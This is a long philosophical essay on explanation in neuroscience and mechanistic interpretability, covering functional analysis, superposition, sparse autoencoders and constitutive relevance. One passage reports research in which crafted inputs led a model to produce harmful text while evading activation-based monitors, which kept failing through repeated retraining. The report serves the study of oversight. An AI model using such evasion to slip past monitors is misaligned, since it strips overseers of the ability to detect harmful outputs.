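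*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) describes Robert Cummins's account of functional analysis, which explains a complex capacity by breaking it into an organised set of simpler ones. Cummins called this set a program. For instance, an accountant's ability to multiply large numbers breaks down into multiplying single digits, carrying and adding. The same analysis fits any machine that follows the same procedure, whether it uses gears or transistors.

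*The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (Weiskopf, 2020) defends two claims about psychology. The first is that psychologists may divide the mind into states and processes of their own choosing, only loosely constrained by other sciences. For example, the distinction between beliefs and desires is equally good whether they sit in two separate memory stores or in one store where each item is marked as a belief or a desire. The second is that a model in these terms can be an adequate explanation by itself. Weiskopf does not claim that it is the only possible explanation, or that psychologists should ignore evidence from the brain.

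### Two devices that search a list

A classic experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Rumana takes from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, shows how much a top-down approach can establish. Suppose two devices each receive a list of digits, then a test digit, and must report whether the test digit was on the list. The first compares the test digit with each item in turn and stops when it finds a match. The second compares it with every item before answering. The two devices always give the same answer, so they compute the same function.

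They differ in how long they take. Let the list have $n$ digits, let each comparison take time $c$, and let a match be equally likely at any position. The average search times are then

$$T_{\text{stop}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n+1}{2}\,c & \text{if the digit is on the list}\\[6pt] n\,c & \text{if it is not} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{all}} = n\,c \ \text{ in both cases.}$$

With five digits and 40 milliseconds per comparison, the first device averages 120 milliseconds when there is a match and 200 when there isn't. The second always takes 200. Sternberg found that people were equally fast with or without a match, and concluded that they unconsciously check the whole list. He chose between the two algorithms without examining any neurons. Shapiro adds that if the question is why people are no faster when there is a match, naming the neurons would not improve the answer.

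A third device, however, compares the test digit with all five items at once. It divides a fixed amount of processing capacity among the comparisons, so each takes five times as long, and it answers when all five have finished. It also takes 200 milliseconds in both cases. Sternberg's result rules out the device that stops early, but it doesn't distinguish a search of the whole list one item at a time from a slower search of all the items at once. Perhaps a cleverer behavioural experiment could, but otherwise someone has to examine the internal mechanism.

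### Mechanism sketches and the mapping requirement

Piccinini and Craver (2011) give the mechanists' best-known reply in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*. They argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure missing, and that filling in that structure turns it into a full mechanistic explanation. In a passage that Weiskopf quotes, they worry that without some connection to components there is no clear difference between a system's actual causal structure and "arbitrary partitions of the system's capacities". The list-searching devices illustrate the problem, because both surviving analyses divide the task sensibly but at most one describes what a given person does.

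Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates three theses in this reply: functional and mechanistic explanations are of the same kind, functional explanations are a type of mechanistic explanation, and functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. Someone could accept the first two and still think a functional analysis is sometimes a sufficient explanation.

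Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the demand for components into a test. A model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between those components. If a model of the one-at-a-time search has a variable for the current position in the list, it passes only if something in the searcher tracks that position and altering that tracker changes which digit the searcher compares next. A formula that only predicts response times from the length of the list fails the test, however accurate its predictions are.

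Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose a looser standard for how closely a model must correspond to the brain. The model must be "runnable", meaning detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour when run. It must also map onto the brain by the same kind of transformation that neuroscientists use to map one animal's brain onto another's. Two monkeys' visual systems don't match neuron for neuron, so it would be odd to demand a closer match from a model than from a second monkey. They think some deep networks are reasonably good mechanistic models of the visual system by this standard.

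Other philosophers reject the requirement even in principle. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, defends computational explanation as a distinct kind of explanation. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analyses a mathematical model that she thinks explains without fitting the mechanist framework. She compares it with what Robert Batterman calls a minimal model, which explains why systems that differ in detail behave alike by showing that the differences don't matter. This is a good case for leaving parts out, because listing one system's parts would not explain what many different systems share.

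### The functionalists' answer

Weiskopf replies to Piccinini and Craver that researchers can make a sketchy model more complete in two ways. They can add detail at the same level, for example by specifying what information a memory store holds and in what format, or they can move down a level and explain how neurons implement the store. He argues that only the first is necessary to complete the original explanation, because the second answers a new question. Similarly, we can explain why a window broke by citing the stone that hit it, without saying where the stone came from. If every explanation needed the level below, neuroscience would be as incomplete as psychology, since neurons have parts too.

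He also denies that we must identify components to tell real cognitive structure from invented structure. His test, which he takes from the philosopher John Campbell, is whether the elements of a model are control variables. Roughly, a control variable is one that can be changed, and changing it makes a large, specific and systematic difference to the outcome. Weiskopf applies this test to the phonological loop, which in Alan Baddeley's model of working memory is a short-term store for sounds together with a process of silent rehearsal. People find a list of similar-sounding words harder to remember than a list of dissimilar ones, but similarity of meaning has no such effect. With written words, the effect of sound disappears if people have to keep repeating an unrelated word while they memorise the list. The model predicts this because the repetition occupies the process that would have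 turned the written words into sounds.

Experiments like these show that psychologists can find real causal structure without knowing where it is in the brain. But a store that researchers can disrupt separately from the rest of the system is a part in the thin sense, wherever its neurons are. Weiskopf's explanation therefore has to meet the bottom-up constraint too, although it doesn't have to say where the parts are or what they are made of. Piccinini and Craver also allow components too diffuse for any tidy structural description. Weiskopf objects that this empties the word "mechanism" of content, but at that point they disagree largely about how to use the word.

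Rumana usefully distinguishes questions about people in general from questions about what happened in one individual on one occasion. The case for omitting structure is that functional generalisations hold across different structures. (Jaegwon Kim doubted even this. Jadeite and nephrite both count as jade, but they are different minerals, so what is true of one may not be true of the other.) Such generality helps with the first kind of question but not the second, where everything that made a difference is relevant. Interpretability researchers often study a single network, so they can't rely much on the argument from generality.

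### Tacit knowledge

Martin Davies proposed a position between pure function and architecture in 1990. He was answering a challenge from W. V. Quine, who asked what makes one set of rules the set that guides a speaker's behaviour when many sets fit it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates Davies's answer with two toy networks that complete sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". In one, every prompt about the Eiffel Tower passes through a shared internal state that leads to "Paris". The other has memorised each prompt separately. The two networks give identical outputs on those prompts, but changing the shared state in the first changes its answer to every Eiffel Tower prompt, while changing one memorised link in the second affects only one prompt.

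Davies would credit only the first network with tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is. He sets three conditions for such knowledge: the inputs and outputs must have meanings, transitions that share a pattern of meaning must have a common cause inside the system, and inputs with similar meanings must share some physical property that engages this common cause. These conditions require a particular causal structure, but it doesn't matter which components provide it.

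Davies thought neural networks fail the last condition, because a network's representation of "coffee" varies with the words around it. Budding replies that similar inputs only need to have nearby representations, and says the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, brings them together. But in a standard transformer the embedding layer gives "coffee" the same starting vector in every sentence, and later layers add the context. Repeated words therefore nearly meet Davies's original condition, while paraphrases with no words in common depend on later layers to bring their representations together.

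Budding cites work by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J as evidence of a common cause. They corrupted the model's activations, restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back a correct answer, and traced facts to MLPs in the middle layers. Then they edited the weights of one MLP so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged.

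Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and there are reasons for caution. Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite another study in which edits reverted when the prompts were paraphrased. Even a perfect edit would show only that prompts about the Eiffel Tower pass through a place where a new fact can override the old one, not that the model had been retrieving the old fact from there.

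### Explaining a network by its task and training

Some researchers explain a network top-down, by what shaped it. In the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins argue that a brain's workings depend on what the animal needs to do, and that training a network on a task captures some of this dependence. If a brain and a network share a difficult goal, few mechanisms can achieve it, so the goal helps to explain why both have the mechanisms they do. For example, the image classifier AlexNet developed stripe-detecting filters like those of cells in the visual cortex, though its training rewarded only correct labels.

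In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson (2021) reports critics' objection that this replaces one black box with another. A network trained to classify sounds may predict activity in the auditory brain better than any hand-built model, even though nobody knows which properties of the sounds its features track.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have now proved versions of the claim that hard tasks have few solutions. They compare two networks, $A$ and $B$, with similar layered designs. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift turns $A$'s values there into $B$'s. They are strongly aligned if each unit in $A$ matches a single unit in $B$, apart from scale. Let $d_\ell^A$ be the number of units in layer $\ell$ of $A$, and let $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of units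 that any network of the given design must really use in that layer to get its error down to $\varepsilon$. If $A$ achieves that error, and the two networks are weakly aligned at layer $\ell$ and at the next layer, then under some technical conditions

$$\text{share of } A\text{'s units with a match in } B \;\geq\; \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell^A}.$$

The proof is easiest to picture for units that output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged, so that their response has a kink at zero. A linear map cannot remove a kink, so two networks that agree before and after the kinks must have them in the same places. A second group of theorems shows that for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, weak alignment at the final layer extends to all earlier layers.

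If a task requires 90 of the 100 units in a layer, at least 90% of the layer's units must have a match. If the layer has 10,000 units and the task still requires only 90, the guarantee falls below 1%. Large trained networks are often highly redundant, so the theorem may guarantee little about them. It also takes the architecture as given, since $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is a minimum over networks that share one architecture. Yamins and Nayebi note that even untrained networks with successful architectures often predict brain responses well above chance. The task therefore explains the result only together with the programmed architecture. Proving that two networks match also doesn't explain what either of them is doing.

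*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues for a more general theory, "learning mechanics", which would derive the course of training from the architecture, data, objective and learning rule. Its evidence includes simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly and simple laws relating performance to scale. The theory would mainly predict coarse statistics, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. It could explain why error falls predictably as networks grow, or why different networks develop similar representations. It would probably not show whether a particular model identifies the subject of a sentence before it selects the verb. The paper leaves such questions to mechanistic interpretability, which it compares to biology.

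Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that mechanistic explanations offer opportunities for control that explanations by general laws do not. This is only partly true of neural networks. A theory of training based on general laws would give engineers a good deal of control over the next network they train, but much less over one they already have.

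### Using a description without claiming that it is real

Other researchers do look inside the network but don't claim to have found its real workings. Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tests. Joshi and colleagues relate this proposal to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that one can accept a theory because it fits the observations without believing its claims about unobservable things. Someone with this attitude might use the features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few patterns, to predict and steer a model without claiming that the model itself works with those patterns. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* instead defines the field as a search for explanations that describe real causes.

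Much of the evidence warrants this kind of caution. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can identify parts of speech with over 97% accuracy. But probes can also learn randomly assigned labels, and Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a probe reads a property and how much the model's performance depends on it. Similarly, if adding a vector to a model's activations makes it refuse more requests, researchers have found a way to control refusal, but they haven't yet shown that the model uses that vector when it refuses on its own.

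This approach leaves out why a description works, and therefore when it will stop working. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical test carries over to new conditions only if the test has ruled out other internal explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere. They cite probes, built on sparse autoencoders, that failed when the data changed. This may be tolerable for a company that can keep retesting a monitor on the data it receives in use, but it is a serious problem for anyone who needs the monitor to work in untested situations.

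Van Fraassen's reason for caution is also weaker here than in physics. He was concerned with things nobody can observe, whereas researchers can record every activation in a network. They don't know whether the network uses a pattern in the way its label suggests, but they can test this with experiments. They can start by asking whether a vector is a control variable in Weiskopf's sense. It would qualify if it changed only refusals, in proportion to its strength and across many kinds of prompt, but not if it also changed the model's tone and accuracy. To show that the model itself uses the pattern to refuse, researchers would also have to remove the pattern on ordinary harmful requests and see whether the refusals stop.

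## Whether a trained network has parts of its own to be found

Even if removing a vector stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, the vector might not be one of the network's parts in the way that a valve is a part of the heart. Many interpretability researchers assume that training gives a network natural parts and that explanation should start by finding them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* states a strong form of this assumption. It holds that a network that generalises contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned, and argues that there is only one. Other people suspect that the work is spread so widely through the network that no separate part does an identifiable job. If they are right, any account that gives jobs to separate parts fails the bottom-up constraint.

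### Near-decomposability

In 1962 Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable. In a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions inside them, for example, heat evens out within a room long before much of it reaches the next one. For an hour or so, an engineer can analyze each room as if the others weren't there. Over a whole day, the engineer can give each room a single temperature and ignore the partitions.

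Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, lists several problems with using strength of interaction to find the parts of a mechanism. How much stronger the interactions within a part must be than those across its boundary depends on what the investigator wants to know. Strong interaction also doesn't guarantee relevance. For example, the shutting of the heart's valves is tightly connected to the sound it makes, but the sound doesn't help pump blood.

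A network's wiring does little to identify its parts. In an ordinary layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before, and the residual stream connects a transformer's components almost as freely. But a layer can be divided in ways other than by unit, because its activations form a vector, and a vector can be described along any set of axes. A network that looks tangled when described neuron by neuron might look nearly decomposable along other directions, so the search for parts has largely become a search for the right directions.

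### Features and superposition

The study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 was part of a project called Circuits, whose researchers proposed in 2020 that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes refers to a pattern inside the network and sometimes to the property that the pattern represents, such as a curve in a picture.

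Researchers first hoped that single neurons would be the patterns. The curve detectors were encouraging, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction. If a layer has $n$ neurons and represents $m$ properties, with $m$ much larger than $n$, its activations are

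$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the direction for property $j$ and $a_j$ is the strength with which that property is present, usually zero. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three properties. The network can use directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

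When only one property is present, the two activations show which it is. But the three directions add up to zero, so an input with all three properties in equal strength produces the same activations as an input with none. Superposition therefore works only if few properties are present at once. That is plausible for text, since a sentence about tennis is rarely also about algebraic geometry. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because the first neuron in this example contributes to all three directions.

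### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from a network's activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder uses $z$ to rebuild $x$ as closely as it can:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

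ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call each entry of $z$ a latent. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the collection of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

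The penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each colour and shape has its own direction of length 1, all the directions are at right angles, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the input is a blue square, $x$ is the blue direction plus the square direction.

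An autoencoder with six latents, one per property, can rebuild $x$ exactly by setting "blue" and "square" to 1, which gives a loss of $0 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. Leaving out "square" would raise the error to 1 and the loss to $1 + 0.1 = 1.1$. An autoencoder with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, can rebuild $x$ with its "blue square" latent alone. That latent's direction also has length 1, so the latent must take the value $\sqrt{2}$, and the loss is $0.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.14$. The nine-latent autoencoder therefore has a lower loss, even though the network represents six properties.

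### Decomposing the weights

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only what a network represents at one point, not how the network computes with it. Some researchers therefore decompose the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. An early method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split a network into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few active on each input. It needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a method that needs less computation, but they still used it only on small models.

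Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have now applied a version to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activations point along $V_c$ and adds a corresponding amount of $U_c$ to the output. A second network estimates which subcomponents each input needs. Training keeps the number of needed subcomponents small and requires the model's output to be preserved when the others are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination.

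The last condition matters because two subcomponents might cancel each other out. Removing only one would change the output, but removing both would not, so a test that removed all the supposedly idle subcomponents together would miss them. The method therefore searches for the most damaging combination of removals. In effect, this tests for near-decomposability, since it checks whether the subcomponents in use can work without the others.

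Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Many had roles that people could describe, and those in attention layers typically spanned several heads. The researchers also used what they had learned to manually edit how the model predicts emotions. But when they kept only the subcomponents that each input was supposed to need, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. When they searched for damaging removals, 20 steps of search found ones that did moderate harm, and 160 steps found ones that made the output useless.

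This is mixed evidence for natural parts. The parts of a nearly decomposable system still interact weakly, and a long enough search through thousands of them could find a combination in which those interactions add up to serious damage. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would not be desirable. They also concede in a footnote that anyone who treats the components as a network's true mechanisms must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy examples.

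### Dictionaries that disagree

If networks have natural parts and sparse autoencoders find them, different autoencoders should find the same ones. Feature splitting was an early sign that they may not. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger autoencoder had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded characters.

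Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these latents only duplicated what the smaller autoencoder already had, but others improved its reconstruction, which showed that it had been incomplete. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar.

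One test of atomicity was to train a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, making it represent each as a combination of a small number of more basic directions. It split a direction for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. Given descriptions of the basic directions, a language model picked the right dictionary direction out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

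Only the second result threatens the idea that networks have natural parts. The first mainly reflects the dictionary's size, since 768 entries could not cover everything in a language model. The Einstein latent suggests that larger dictionaries contain compounds, like the blue square. But the basic directions accounted for only 55% of the variation among the larger dictionary's directions, so the Einstein latent may not reduce entirely to "famous", "German" and "scientist".

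Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Then they paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and their decoder directions did too.

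Even by this generous standard, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. A larger pair trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight autoencoders, and many of these had clear interpretations. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders trained with the $\lambda$ penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

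Disagreement between autoencoders doesn't prove that a network has no natural parts. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations in a 100-dimensional space, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200. These directions were the activations' natural parts by construction, and some occurred much more often than others, as the properties of real text do. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

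### Random directions and random networks

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual tests distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. On a layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had fixed at random or kept close to random starting values. These versions did nearly as well as the ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily the latents could be described, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known properties, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model.

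In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described what each latent responded to and used that description to judge which words in new passages activated the latent. In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed in fresh noise for every word.

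The result makes sense because even a random network gives a repeated word the same starting vector, so some of the text's structure survives the random arithmetic. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words. Those from trained networks responded to more varied words in later layers, as one would expect if the networks had learned something more abstract. An easily described latent may therefore reflect the text, and researchers need other evidence before attributing it to the network's learned organisation.

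Stability across autoencoder seeds is better evidence. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders on a trained GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised one. For the trained network, many latents reappeared across seeds under a wide range of matching standards. Most of this stability was absent for the random network, even though its latents could still get high scores for their descriptions. Training evidently gives the activations some structure that different autoencoders recover.

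### Stable subspaces and atomic features

Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment used 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in nearly every run, and 10% in almost none. Paulo and Belrose used other models, layers and dictionary sizes and also required encoder directions to match, so their figures are not directly comparable with these. The researchers then compared the effects of removing stable and unstable latents. They removed four times as many unstable latents, to allow for how rarely those were active, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones.

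The individual directions of the unstable latents differed between runs, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the activation space each time, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other measuring along two diagonals.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data in 32 dimensions to check that this could happen. They used 80 directions spread through the whole space and 20 confined to a single plane. Different autoencoders reliably found the 80, but any given latent for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder. The researchers note that this demonstrates a possible cause of instability but doesn't show that it explains every unstable latent in a real model. The shared region in GPT-2 is far bigger than a plane, with an effective dimension around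 60% of the layer's, so it can hardly count as a single part with a single job.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest recent case for natural parts. They assume that a model's representation of any text is a sum of at most $K$ "atomic" directions, drawn from a total of $M$, where $K$ is small. They then prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary of directions can exactly reproduce the representation of every text with fewer than $K$ directions each. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ of them for some texts.

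One condition of the theorem is that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together, in strengths that vary enough. If everything blue and square is equally blue and equally square, a single "blue square" direction describes it perfectly. But if some things are very blue and only roughly square, a single direction can't describe them all, and the rival dictionary fails. Taken literally, the condition also requires things that are red and blue at once. The theorem establishes how little freedom there would be in choosing the atoms if they existed in this form, but it can't show that they do.

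Peng and colleagues therefore predict that a small autoencoder will find the most common atoms, and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this using autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, whereas principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, usually produced no shared components and never more than 15%. Some broad latents that had split in medium-sized dictionaries came back in the largest ones, as the theory predicts.

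This is good evidence that some directions don't depend on the size of the dictionary or the choice of text, and it fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that autoencoders mainly recover the most common directions. But the experiments examined the vectors the models produce, and a direction could be a stable and natural unit for describing those vectors without being a unit in the computation that produced them.

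### Doubts about separable parts

Kästner and Crook recommend Bechtel and Richardson's strategies of decomposition and localisation for neural networks, but Bechtel and Richardson themselves had doubts about applying them there. Near the end of *Discovering Complexity*, they discuss connectionist models, the small neural networks that cognitive scientists were building in the 1980s. Each unit in these models does something very simple that is not recognisably a sub-task of what the network does. The pattern of connections explains most of the network's behaviour, so there may be no intermediate sub-tasks to assign to components.

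In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability for taking a reductionist approach to systems too complex for it. They recommended starting from representations spread across many units instead of trying to work out what each small component does. This is a convincing objection to explaining models neuron by neuron, an aim most researchers in the field have already abandoned. It applies less to the methods described above, which look for directions and subcomponents that cut across neurons and heads. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism, arguing that a mechanistic explanation need not treat smaller parts as more important or more real than larger ones.

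Another doubt comes from multiple realisation inside a single network, where different activations can produce the same behaviour. Bailey and colleagues (2024) tested monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful output, some of them built on sparse autoencoders. They searched for inputs that would make the model produce harmful text without triggering the monitor. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. The researchers retrained a monitor on all the earlier attacks more than 70 times, and each time they found a new attack that evaded it. Networks can also compensate for components that researchers remove.

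The experiments show that the model can reach the same kind of output from many different internal states, including states that the monitors had learned to classify as harmless. This doesn't establish the stronger conclusion some critics draw, that a behaviour such as producing harmful text has no fixed parts behind it and that a method which explains AI systems by separating out causal components is bound to be limited. Each route to the output could still have identifiable parts, though monitoring one route wouldn't catch every case. A monitor may also have been detecting a pattern that usually accompanies harmful output without helping to produce it, in which case evading the monitor shows little about the parts that do produce it.

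Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest treating the choice of part as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode what task an animal is doing after excluding all the neurons that individually respond to it, so looking for single neurons there would miss much of the organisation. In some image networks, however, changing single interpretable units changes the network's behaviour. Hu and colleagues say the choice is limited both by the phenomenon, which determines what kind of organisation an explanation has to capture, and by evidence from neighbouring levels. For example, if someone proposes that a neuron does a job, researchers can check whether the surrounding population can do it without that neuron.

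### One true decomposition, or several

Williams and colleagues think much of this debate rests on the mistaken assumption that a network has one correct decomposition. Researchers often write as if this were true, and therefore treat feature splitting as a failure to find that decomposition. A biologist can look for mechanisms in an ecosystem, an organism, an organ or a cell, and none of these is the single correct level. On this view, a latent for base64 and separate latents for its letters and digits may both be good units. Williams and colleagues recommend judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and expect the best choice to vary with the researcher's purpose.

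Perhaps a neutral criterion could still favor one description of a network's parts over the others. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) prefer the shortest description that is accurate enough. They point out that even a network's layers need not match its working parts, because one can often rewrite a computation to use fewer layers.

For the coloured shapes, which dictionary gives the shorter description depends on how one measures length. Naming one of nine latents takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. Naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes the same number, and the six-latent dictionary has three fewer directions to write down, so its total description is shorter. But in a code that allows any two of the six latents to occur together, each input takes $\log_2 15 \approx 3.91$ bits. With enough inputs, the nine-latent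 dictionary then gives the shorter total description. Gauderis and colleagues accept that the complexity of an explanation depends partly on who is interpreting it, and propose a measurable substitute based on the model's structure.

A realist can accept a good deal of pluralism. On the realist position Kaiser describes, researchers choose the phenomenon, as Werberich also grants, but once they have fully specified it, the world determines the boundaries of its mechanism. Mechanisms for different phenomena can then all be real, even when one is nested inside another. William Wimsatt has defended a "piecemeal" realism for systems that different theories divide along boundaries that don't coincide. Bechtel went further in 2015, arguing that scientists impose the boundaries and that mechanisms therefore don't exist as bounded things. Kaiser replies that this seems to leave loose entities and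 activities, with no fact about which of them belong to which mechanism.

The realist's reply works well for feature splitting, since letters and digits are parts of base64 text much as cells are parts of organs. It doesn't work as easily for random seeds, because two autoencoders that differ only in their seed do not describe a larger and a smaller mechanism. Where their latents differ but cover the same region, a realist can say that the region is real and the axes within it are a matter of convenience, like the surveyors' north and east. But if one dictionary implies that removing a certain direction will affect only the choice between "is" and "are", and the other implies that it will also change the tense, at least one of them is wrong about the network.

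## How experiments decide which parts belong to a mechanism

However researchers divide a system, they have to find out which parts help produce the phenomenon. Most of what is in the skull plays no specific role when someone reads a word. Philosophers call the relation between a phenomenon and the parts of its mechanism constitutive relevance. Craver gave the best-known account of how to establish it in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), where he argued that a good explanation in neuroscience describes all the relevant parts and nothing else.

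### Mutual manipulability

Craver's test combines two experiments. Suppose researchers suspect that a patch of visual cortex helps people read. In the bottom-up experiment, they stimulate or suppress the patch and see whether reading changes. In the top-down experiment, they get someone to read and see whether activity in the patch changes. If both experiments show an effect, reading and the patch's activity are mutually manipulable, and because the patch is also part of the reader, it belongs to the mechanism. If neither experiment shows an effect, the patch doesn't belong.

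Using both experiments avoids mistakes that either one alone would lead to. Stopping a person's heart also stops them from reading, but reading a word hardly changes what the heart does, so the heart is only a background condition. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform mental tasks, but Craver notes that preventing the increase doesn't stop them from performing the task, so the extra blood is a by-product.

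Craver's main statement of his test doesn't settle cases like these, where researchers most need a test. It lets them include a part if both experiments have an effect and exclude it if neither does, but for the heart and for the blood flow, only one of the two experiments has an effect. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, find Craver's remarks about the test's logical strength hard to reconcile. They point out that he nevertheless uses it to exclude parts, and he excludes blood flow because of the bottom-up experiment alone.

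### Intervening on a whole

Craver took his standard for a good experiment from James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention to test whether one thing affects another may affect the second only through the first. If a drug lowers blood pressure and also causes headaches directly, giving people the drug won't show whether low blood pressure causes headaches.

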